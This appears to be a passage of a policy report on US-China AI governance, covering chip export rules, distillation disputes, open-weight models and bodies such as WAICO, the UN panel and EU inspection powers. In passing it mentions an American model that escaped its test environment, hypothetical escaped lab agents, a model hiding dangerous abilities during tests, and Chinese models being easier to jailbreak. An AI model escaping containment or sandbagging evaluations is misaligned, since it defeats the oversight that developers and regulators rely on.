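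Kendra Schaefer, who follows technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, still counts the ministry's statement as a rejection of a coordinated slowdown. She argued on the Trivium China Podcast that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS told Lianhe Zaobao that Amodei's measures could be justified on security and intellectual property grounds, but that they become competition policy if the real test of each is whether it delays China.

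Chinese state media also questioned Amodei's motives. *China Daily* called the essay a "self-serving bid for profit". In June, a Fudan research center had raised the same suspicion about an earlier Anthropic call for a slowdown or pause. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the company had reportedly filed confidentially for a share offering days before that call. A company near the front of the field could profit from a slowdown that kept every company in its current position. But the only step Amodei took immediately was to let in outside evaluators, which constrained only Anthropic.

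Trump also rejected a slowdown, calling the push for one part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, NPR reported. The American government had therefore made Beijing no offer, and Beijing was responding to a company's chief executive. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed a slower pace but did not publicly endorse the measures against China, according to OhmyNews.

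Nobody knows how Xi would answer an American president who offered limits on both countries. Two weeks after Guo's reply, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, told *Newsweek* that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes", according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). He did not explain what the brakes would be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the incident channel in November and again called for coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", the condition that Beijing dislikes most.

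### Chips that China cannot buy or rent

The United States has loosened some of its chip controls this year but kept others. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the Commerce Department reviews license applications for certain chips. The administration then allowed limited sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive. Buyers must also screen their own customers so that banned organizations cannot use the chips remotely. Domino Theory reported in May that Washington had not agreed to loosen its controls on more advanced designs such as the B30A.

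Chinese companies could still train models on better chips without bringing them into China, by renting them in data centers in countries such as Malaysia. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a rule against this on November 16, as Trump left for Asia to meet Xi.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly the output of 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A Chinese start-up could rent 500 such chips in Malaysia without triggering the new requirement. A company that needed 5,000 could not avoid the limit by spreading them over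 several linked data centers, because the rule counts those together. Developers of the most capable models typically use many thousands of chips.

The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that the rule is not a ban, since suppliers can apply for licenses. Operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get one. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. But suppliers now also need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final user is, unless the recipient is an American company that files reports.

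The rule's timing and authorship made it especially awkward for the AI talks. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives its effective date as November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Commerce Department said the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury also leads the American side of the AI dialogue, so the same department is offering China cooperation on AI risks while restricting its access to computing power.

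*China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that in July Xi criticized the "overstretching" of national security. The Commerce Ministry accuses Washington of seeking a monopoly on computing power. If the United States wants China's help on the safety of the most advanced models but denies it the chips to build them, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society said in comments to NPR, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

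The objection has not stopped the talks. Beijing held talks with Washington in September while older chip controls were in force, and its account of the Shenzhen meeting was calm despite the new rule. The closest thing to a precondition came on August 30, when Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's social media account, wrote that Washington must prove that American AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" talks, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The two sides met three weeks later, although no such federal rules existed. Either Beijing dropped the condition or it did not regard the September talks as substantive.

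Beijing's handling of the H200 also weakens its complaint. It has avoided buying the chip in order to develop its own industry, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. A government that wanted only more computing power would have bought it. Fudan University's researchers suggest a reason for the caution. They see Washington's "selective, conditional approval" as a compromise that keeps the Chinese market without giving China a stable supply. If Washington can withdraw permission at any time, China has good reason not to depend on the chip.

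China can also put pressure on the United States, because it supplies rare earths that American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. In 2025 it guaranteed their supply in return for lower tariffs. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that Washington must "tread carefully" for this reason, and added that American data centers depend on Chinese components.

### Copying models by asking them questions

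Companies routinely distill their own models, using a large model's answers to train a smaller, cheaper one. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

In April the White House accused China of taking intellectual property from American AI laboratories "on an industrial scale" (Zhou, *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims*, 2026). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and identified the American models that each had allegedly distilled, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They also alleged that the Chinese government knew about the distillation (China Economic Review, *China warns of retaliation against US AI distillation allegations*, 2026).

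The Commerce Ministry answered the next day. It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It said American developers have themselves reported distilling Chinese models, so calling it an attack when Chinese companies do it is a double standard. The ministry also accused Washington of using security agencies to protect private companies' profits.

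The ministry then said China was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" on the basis of equality and mutual benefit, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry did not make the talks conditional on Washington withdrawing the accusation, and it threatened to respond only to sanctions, not to the accusation itself.

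The charge of a double standard is only partly convincing, because Chinese developers publish many models under licenses that let others build on them, while American laboratories generally forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. The ministry replies that some American companies abuse their market position by putting unfair terms, including overly broad geographic restrictions, in their user agreements, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. Excluding a whole country's customers may be unfair, but that would not show that the six companies were innocent. The ministry called the accusation baseless without addressing the agencies' claims about particular models.

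By mid-September the Trump administration had not sanctioned the companies or put them on its export blacklist over distillation, NDTV reported. In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology from their systems, and China's Foreign Ministry repeated its complaint that the United States defines national security too broadly, according to Global Times. That order restricted the government's own purchases, so it tested the threat less than a sanction would.

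### Why China gives its models away

Washington has made no comparable official demand on open-weight models. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that Washington places no restrictions on American ones and that its 2025 AI Action Plan praised their "geostrategic value". The pressure comes from people outside the administration who worry that anyone, including a terrorist, can download a powerful Chinese model.

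China supports open release for commercial and diplomatic reasons. Free models spread quickly, and other developers build on them. About 70 percent of the adapted models on Hugging Face now start from a Chinese one, according to the Trivium China Podcast. On OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, Chinese models handled almost half the traffic in the first week of September and had been ahead of American models for 19 weeks, OhmyNews reported. In diplomacy, the Commerce Ministry points out that Chinese open-source models are available to companies around the world, including American ones. Limits on open release would therefore hurt China more than the United States, whose leading companies mostly sell access to closed models.

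Xie Feng also argues that openness improves security rather than weakening it. He told *Newsweek* that an open-weight Chinese model had come "to the rescue" when an American model escaped from its test environment in July. His example shows that defenders can use open models but doesn't rule out their use by attackers, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. MacCarthy and Schonander call the security of open models an unsolved technical problem and suggest that the two countries work on it together. They also warn Washington not to use the talks to push China away from open release, because Beijing would see that as a disguised attempt to hold back its industry.

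Beijing could still change its policy for its own reasons. Schaefer thinks a major security incident might persuade it to control releases, but she doubts it would then tell others what had happened. Judging by its response to COVID-19, she expects it would close itself off instead.

### The case that Beijing wants concessions

Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, thinks China sees Washington's wish for talks as a chance to win concessions and close the gap in AI. He would keep the talks but limit them to safety, while the United States tightens its export controls to "expand the U.S. lead in AI as much as possible", according to Domino Theory. He argues that with a large lead, Washington could choose the regulations it thinks best and then push China to adopt them.

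Others support parts of this. Bessent doubts that Beijing would be having the same conversation if China were ahead. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* also argues for keeping the US lead. The company expects that if Chinese models caught up, developers in both countries would rush out products and both governments would hesitate to regulate them. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property.

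China's record partly supports McGuire. When Beijing cut military contacts over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, it also suspended talks on climate change and law enforcement. In 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support the cyber-theft of trade secrets to help its companies. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in ChinaTalk that the promise was short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. He adds that a government that wants nothing to change can benefit from talks alone, by citing them as a reason to delay tougher measures.

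But the talks have brought Beijing few visible concessions. The September AI announcements included no relief on chip controls, and two months later the controls became tighter. If China joined the talks mainly for chips, it has so far stayed without getting any. McGuire could answer that Beijing is patient, or that the talks helped delay sanctions over distillation. But NDTV attributes Washington's restraint mainly to rare earths, which would give China leverage even without an AI dialogue.

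Contrary to McGuire, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening export controls in exchange for a safety pact. He calls the controls an act of aggression that failed to stop China from building powerful AI. Beijing would then gain from the talks in the way McGuire fears, but Mallaby thinks the pact would be worth it.

### Talks without a price

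MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, give McGuire a simpler answer, that neither side has to concede anything if the two only share information. They would keep chips, open-weight models and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. Each government would describe how it tests models for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and each would adopt whatever it found useful for itself. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Their example is the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, in which each country affirmed a policy that already suited it.

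This removes most of the opportunity for blackmail. It also limits what the talks can achieve, because a purely parallel process cannot produce a rule, such as a slowdown, that either side would follow only if the other did too. Washington also cannot decide alone to keep the talks separate, since Beijing has called the dialogue integral to the whole relationship and could bring up chips at any session.

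Kimmel accepts many of the hawks' complaints but not their conclusion. He argues that chips already have their own economic channel and that the two governments will never agree on censorship, but that they can still discuss dangers that threaten both. He asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six people from unofficial AI dialogues, to rate twelve possible topics for value and chance of progress.

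The former officials gave better than even odds to only two topics: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about almost every topic. Across both groups, the topics that best combined value and feasibility were nuclear risk, biosecurity controls on models, threats from non-state groups, and AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. The sample was small, with only thirteen people, all from Kimmel's own circle. But those who had dealt most directly with Chinese officials were the most doubtful, and even they did not consider the talks pointless.

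### The Chinese case against Washington

A common Chinese argument is that Washington calls its own advantage "safety". The director of a Fudan University institute on cyberspace governance made this argument in Global Times in October. He described a "hegemonic anxiety" that leads Washington to treat any narrowing of the gap as a threat. In his account, Washington restricts China, China builds up its own technology in response, and Washington then calls this a new danger and adds restrictions. He warned that in such a climate, the language of arms control could make one-sided limits look like neutral rules and write the present gap into international law.

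The author did not reject arms control altogether. He was responding to former US Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, who had urged both countries to learn from Cold War agreements, and he thought the comparison deserved serious attention. He proposed arrangements on incident reporting, tests for agents that exceed their permissions, emergency communication and human control over critical systems. Apart from the agent tests, his proposals are close to what Bessent says he wants.

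American conduct supports some of the complaint. Anthropic gave about 150 organizations in 15 countries access to its Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in their systems. None of the initial participants was Chinese, and the company refused a Chinese think tank's request. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and a safer version of it. The government later lifted the restrictions on the safer version but not on Mythos. Chinese banks and power companies therefore faced a new kind of attack without the best tool for finding flaws in their own systems. Washington had an obvious reason to restrict access, since the same tool could help Chinese hackers find flaws in American systems.

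The accusation that American safety warnings disguise a wish to stay ahead is less fair, because Amodei, McGuire and Bessent all say openly that they want the United States to stay ahead. The administration that tightened the chip rules rejects a slowdown, while the executive who most wants one has accepted outside evaluators in his own company. Wanting to lead does not make a warning about AI false, and Beijing has issued many of the same warnings.

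### Chinese statements and Chinese conduct

Besides Xi's warning about loss of control, MIRI's memo listing encouraging Chinese statements includes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's 2025 remark that reckless competition would produce a "gray rhino", a large, obvious danger that people ignore. That July, Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework "as soon as possible". The memo leaves out chips, distillation and the contradictory statements of state media. Nearly everything in it is a statement rather than an action that required Beijing to give something up.

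Beijing joined the Lima statement, agreed to the incident channel and is preparing a mandatory safety standard for agents. But it still doesn't require companies to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. It has accepted no limit on how fast its companies develop AI and has not described any inspection it would allow. Kimmel thinks Beijing is reluctant to offer the openness that arms control needs. He sees a parallel in its nuclear policy, where China is building up its forces instead of negotiating from a weaker position.

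These facts are consistent with a government that fears AI accidents but fears permanent inferiority more, or with one that likes to look responsible and gain time by doing so. The first explanation seems somewhat more likely, because China is drafting rules on AI agents that would bind its own companies and win it nothing from Washington. But the steps China has taken with the United States so far have required it to give up little, so they can't show which explanation is right.

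### What would show whether Beijing is sincere

Some future acts would be harder to explain both ways.

| Event | If Beijing mainly wants to reduce risk | If Beijing mainly wants concessions or time |
|---|---|---|
| Washington adds a chip control or sanctions a company for distillation | It retaliates in trade but keeps the AI talks and incident channel open. | It suspends them, or offers to resume them in return for relief. |
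| An agent escapes from a Chinese laboratory | It warns Washington before Washington finds out. | It says nothing, or reports only what others already know. |
| A Chinese company prepares to release a dangerous open-weight model | It requires tests first, whatever American rules are. | It offers to require tests only if Washington gives something in return. |
| Washington offers limits that bind both countries | It proposes terms, including some way to check compliance. | It demands chips before it will discuss terms. |

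The November chip rule was a first, incomplete test of McGuire's view, because nobody outside the two governments knows whether the round of AI talks planned for that month took place. If Chinese officials postponed it because of the rule, that would support McGuire, but a delay for more preparation would be little evidence either way.

A warning from Beijing about an escaped agent would be the most convincing act, because it would expose a weakness to a rival. Silence would be weaker evidence, because officials might hide an accident from Washington even if they wanted the talks to succeed. A rule on testing open-weight models would be much easier to observe, because companies everywhere could read it. It would also slow some of China's most successful exports.

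Washington could also test whether Beijing would reciprocate, without giving up anything on chips. If an American model found a serious flaw in open-source software that both countries use, the Treasury could send Beijing the fix through the incident channel before the flaw became public. Former officials in Kimmel's survey thought this was one of the few subjects on which progress was likely. Beijing would have nothing to bargain over, and Washington could see whether Beijing ever sent a fix back.

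## Who should write the rules: the United Nations, WAICO and smaller groups of states

Beijing wants governments to negotiate AI rules mainly at the United Nations, with every state taking part as an equal, and to treat access to AI as seriously as safety. In July 2026 it also founded its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its members can discuss safety rules, but it has no inspectors to check whether anyone follows them.

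The UN suits China for practical reasons. Each of the 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly, and most are developing countries, many of them with close ties to Beijing. The Assembly's resolutions on AI are not binding, and China can veto binding measures in the Security Council. Beijing can therefore offer poorer countries a voice on AI without letting the UN impose rules on Chinese companies.

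### From the 2023 Initiative to WAICO

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure program. Its main principle is that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or "social system". The phrase "social system" protects one-party rule from foreign objections. The Initiative opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and supports talks at the UN about a new international institution. It also favors testing AI systems according to their risk, but does not specify who would do the testing.

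In March 2024 China backed an American resolution in the UN General Assembly on safe and trustworthy AI. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on "capacity-building", which means helping countries get the skills, data and equipment to use AI. More than 140 countries sponsored it, and the United States supported it. The two governments could support each other's resolutions partly because neither provided for any verification.

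Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. Most of its 13 points concern industry, data, computing infrastructure, energy and standards. One deals directly with safety and recommends risk assessment, testing, information sharing and emergency response, all of which governments could carry out separately.

Li proposed WAICO at the same conference. Outlook Business's *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described the proposal as a complement to UN efforts and a counterweight to Western rule-making. A year later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing ceremony and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

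In these documents, development usually comes before safety. WAICO's founding treaty lists dealing with AI risks as one of its four purposes. But according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, WAICO's three work priorities are training and technology for developing countries, matching those who need AI with those who supply it, and supporting the UN. Xi gave safety more room in his July 2026 speech in Shanghai, where it was one of four main themes, as Xiao noted.

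This order makes sense for many governments, because a country with few data centers and no advanced AI developers has more to gain this year from trained staff than from a rule about runaway AI agents. Xi offered such countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

### Who has joined

Twenty-nine countries signed the Agreement on July 16, 2026. Iran, Vietnam, Sudan, Togo and Brunei followed on July 31, at a meeting described in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November Beijing counted 38 founding members. SESEC names 37 of them:

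| Region | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 16 | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
| Africa | 13 | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
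| Europe | 3 | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

According to a Chinese estimate quoted by SESEC, these countries account for nearly half of the world's land and people. Few of them develop advanced AI. India is not on the list, and no member of the EU or the G7 group of rich democracies signed in July, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* pointed out.

Signing does not make a country a full member. The Agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on November 6 in a one-sentence decision, and the Foreign Ministry said China was the first country to ratify, according to Xinhua. Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026).

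It is unclear who the third is, or whether there is one yet. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives November 26 as both the date the Agreement takes effect and the date of the Russian government's decree, so the outlet may have confused the two.

### Votes and money

According to an article-by-article review of the Agreement by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, WAICO has a Council and a Secretariat. The Council, made up of all members, makes the decisions and elects a chairperson, and the Secretariat in Shanghai carries out its decisions. The Council can meet only if two-thirds of the members attend. It tries to reach consensus, and if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

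The table shows how few votes that could take if only the minimum number attended and all of them voted.

| Members | Minimum attendance | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Eighteen countries could therefore decide for 38. Magliveras worries that with only three members a single vote might be enough. With two members present, two-thirds rounds up to two votes, so one vote could be enough only if the other member abstained.

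China has no veto under these rules and could lose a vote. Its influence comes from having proposed WAICO, hosting it, keeping the official copy of the Agreement, and offering members technology that most of them cannot build.

Members will pay annual contributions on the scale used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which sorts countries into ten classes plus an extra one for the least developed. The Council may also take members' wealth into account. WAICO can earn money from joint projects and accept gifts from other governments, companies and individuals, as long as the Council approves and the gifts do not distort its purposes. AI companies could therefore help fund an organization that discusses rules for them, though the financial regulations, which the Council has yet to adopt, could limit such gifts.

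### Can WAICO set or check a safety rule?

WAICO might be able to set safety rules, though the Agreement limits it to civilian AI. One of its functions, according to Magliveras's English summary of the Agreement, is to "align and coordinate" its members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. He thinks the Council could also adopt binding principles without a new treaty, but this is speculation, since none of the functions he lists expressly gives the Council power to bind members on safety.

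WAICO has no stated power to check compliance. Its functions do not include testing models, visiting laboratories, collecting incident reports or punishing a member that breaks a rule. Its Council could create a testing center as a subsidiary body, but a laboratory could refuse it access.

This list includes the word "align", so the English shorthand "stability, not alignment" needs qualifying. China won't join the US camp, but it invites other countries to align their AI policies with one another through WAICO, an organization it designed. Members join by choice and can leave with a year's notice.

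WAICO may influence practice without formal authority. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), research fellow Veronika Blablová sees WAICO so far as mostly a grouping of projects that China already runs with individual countries. She expects norms to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. If Zambia, for example, trained its officials in Shanghai and built a public service on a Chinese model, it might adopt Chinese tests along with the software, without any vote in the Council.

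That could be good or bad for safety. Blablová cites studies that found some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into breaking their own rules than comparable Western ones. WAICO would spread these weaknesses if it only helped Chinese developers sell their models, but every country using the models would benefit if it also persuaded the developers to test more thoroughly.

### What China signed at the AI summits

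Since 2023 governments have held a series of AI summits outside the UN, separate from those on military AI.

| Summit | What China accepted | What China did not join |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | A declaration on the risks of advanced AI | An arrangement for governments and companies to test models before release |
| Seoul, May 2024 | No government statement | A ministerial statement on AI safety, innovation and inclusion |
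| Paris, February 2025 | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain declined | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A declaration on spreading AI's benefits, which the United States and Britain also endorsed | None |

The pattern is clearest at the Bletchley summit, where China joined 27 other countries and the EU on the first day in warning of possible "catastrophic" harm from AI. On the second day a smaller group, mostly American allies, met with the leading companies and agreed on testing. The hosts had not planned a role for China in that group, so its absence does not prove that it refused to join.

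The Seoul summit is better evidence of reluctance, because Chinese officials attended but did not sign the ministers' statement. The signatories aimed to set common thresholds for severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Beijing's reasons for not signing are unclear. It may have objected to the thresholds, or to a summit whose leaders' session included only the G7, the EU and a few partners. One Chinese company, Z.ai, did sign a separate set of voluntary safety commitments for developers.

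China began signing summit declarations again when the summits shifted their focus from safety toward access and development. The declarations it accepted in Paris and New Delhi are non-binding and include no inspections. It is unclear whether China would accept a stricter text from a more inclusive meeting, because no summit has proposed one.

### The UN's panel and Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025 through Resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who review existing research and report on AI's risks and benefits, but they are not allowed to tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments and other groups. It first met in July 2026, the same month China founded WAICO.

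China supported both bodies. Two of the panel's members are Chinese, the most the rules allow from one country. When the Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against it.

Neither body can inspect a company. The panel could review the break-in at Hugging Face because the facts were already public. If a Chinese or American laboratory kept a similar accident secret, the panel would have no right to see its records.

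According to Magliveras, the UN has done little of substance to regulate AI, and no treaty is under discussion. He suggests that WAICO's work could become a basis for the UN's next steps. China Economic Review, relaying the Chinese magazine Caixin, described WAICO as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. Beijing presents WAICO as support for the UN, and the Agreement commits it to promote convergence with the UN's work. Beijing can sincerely want the UN at the center and also want a place to prepare positions with friendly states, as Western governments do in the G7.

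### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in late 2025 to protect supply chains for AI and chips. Its early partners included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Britain. The EU later joined as a whole, according to Zerkalo.az, an Azerbaijani news site that relayed a report from Brussels.

Li proposed WAICO about five months before the United States launched its Pax Silica coalition, so WAICO does not appear to have originated as a response to it, although Xiao reported that some in Washington regard it as one. Rivalry between the two may still have made Beijing hurry.

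They also have different aims. Pax Silica is mainly about who can buy and make the equipment behind AI. It does not set rules for how models should behave or give its partners the right to inspect each other's laboratories. The closest thing to inspection is in American export law, which allows Commerce Department officials to visit foreign buyers and check where controlled chips have gone. Those visits cover hardware, and foreign governments have no equivalent right to visit American laboratories.

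### The EU's binding rules

The EU has the strongest inspection powers of the designs compared here. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and, if the documents are not enough, to evaluate a model itself. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

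These powers apply to any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A company can avoid them by staying out of the EU market. They would not cover an experimental model that a company used only inside its laboratory in China.

The EU's approach fits Beijing's principles better than it first appears. The 2023 Initiative says companies supplying AI to other countries should respect those countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. By that standard, China has little ground to object if the Commission examines a Chinese model sold in Germany. Chinese regulators claim the same authority over chatbots offered to the public in China.

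### Britain's "Manchester Compact"

On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

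The compact has an advantage over WAICO and Pax Silica because China and the United States both belong to the G20. Burnham's main demand is also close to Xi's phrase about keeping AI under human control, so Beijing could easily accept it.

The independent checks are the difficult part. Britain has not settled who would carry them out, or whether they would cover the models, the companies' paperwork or governments' promises. If each country appointed its own checkers, China could name a state institute and change little. Foreign checkers would need access that neither Beijing nor Washington has offered.

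### Who may inspect whom

Suppose a Chinese company sells access to a new closed model in Kenya, Germany and Japan, and researchers suspect that the model hides dangerous abilities during tests.

| Design | Who could act | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| **WAICO** | Kenya, as a member | Raise the matter in the Council, but not examine the model |
| **UN bodies** | Any government, or the scientific panel | Discuss the case or review published evidence |
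| **Pax Silica** | Japan, as a partner | Coordinate on supply chains, but not examine the model |
| **EU law** | The European Commission | Demand access, evaluate the model and fine the company |
| **Manchester Compact** | Not settled | Depends on what "independent checks" means |

Only the EU could force the company to open the model, and only because the company does business there. Japan or Kenya could still ban the product under its own laws.

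None of these designs lets one state send inspectors into another state's laboratories, so China is not alone in avoiding foreign scrutiny at home. Its position differs from that of Western advocates of verified commitments, such as Dario Amodei.

### Does Beijing's approach protect governments?

Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 makes the main criticism in CEIAS's collection. He argues that China's idea of equality among states rests on "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each government controls the technology and information inside its borders. In practice, he writes, this means accepting state control of information and setting aside human rights law.

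He adds that Beijing favors UN meetings in which governments decide over those in which companies, engineers and citizens' groups also take part, such as the Internet Governance Forum. Treating states as equals does not give their citizens a say, which matters for oversight because groups outside government often expose abuses that governments would prefer to hide.

WAICO's structure largely supports his view. Myanmar's military government could use AI to track its opponents, and Magliveras describes no WAICO body the victims could complain to. The Agreement refers to "ethical" and "human-centric" AI, but those references do not give victims a way to complain.

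The Western alternative, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, obliges its parties to protect human rights and democracy, but according to Magliveras, none of its signatories had ratified it by August 2026.

Critics also say that China is building a bloc. Blablová thinks WAICO could give China "a standing constituency for its UN positions", along with more partners and openings for its technology. Caster is troubled that Serbia, a candidate for EU membership, joined as a founder.

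The evidence that WAICO is a bloc is weaker. Brazil, Kenya and South Africa are members, and none reliably follows Beijing. China has also invited the European Commission to join, according to Zerkalo.az. In November 2026 Ambassador Xie Feng invited the United States in *People's Daily*, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. China risks little by inviting governments that are likely to refuse. A better test will be whether WAICO's members begin to vote together on AI at the UN when their own interests differ.

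### Who gets left out?

Beijing replies that the present system already excludes most of the world. A commentary in *Economic Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, said in November that governance was fragmented and developing countries were badly under-represented.

A UN advisory body reached a similar conclusion in 2024 after looking at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul statements and the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The G7 countries took part in all seven, and 118 countries took part in none.

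American officials have given Beijing more to cite. According to Fudan University, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in May 2026 of putting "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and rolling the models out to the world. A government in Africa could fairly ask why it should accept either American or Chinese values. Blablová thinks rapid changes in American policy, including on who may use Anthropic's models, make China look like the steadier partner.

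The reply is convincing about representation, but it does not address Caster's point, because a government can have an equal vote and still refuse all outside scrutiny. WAICO also leaves out most countries for now, though any state may apply and few of the smaller Western groups are as open.

China's own diplomacy doesn't always follow the principle of equal standing. On October 23 Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The practical case for this is that a rule on escaped agents would achieve little unless the two leading AI powers accepted it. But if they wrote the rule first, Brazil and Kenya could only accept or reject it.

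Beijing could reconcile the two ideas by bringing a draft agreed with Washington to the UN and letting other countries amend it. The Trump administration, which rejects global governance of AI, would probably resist.
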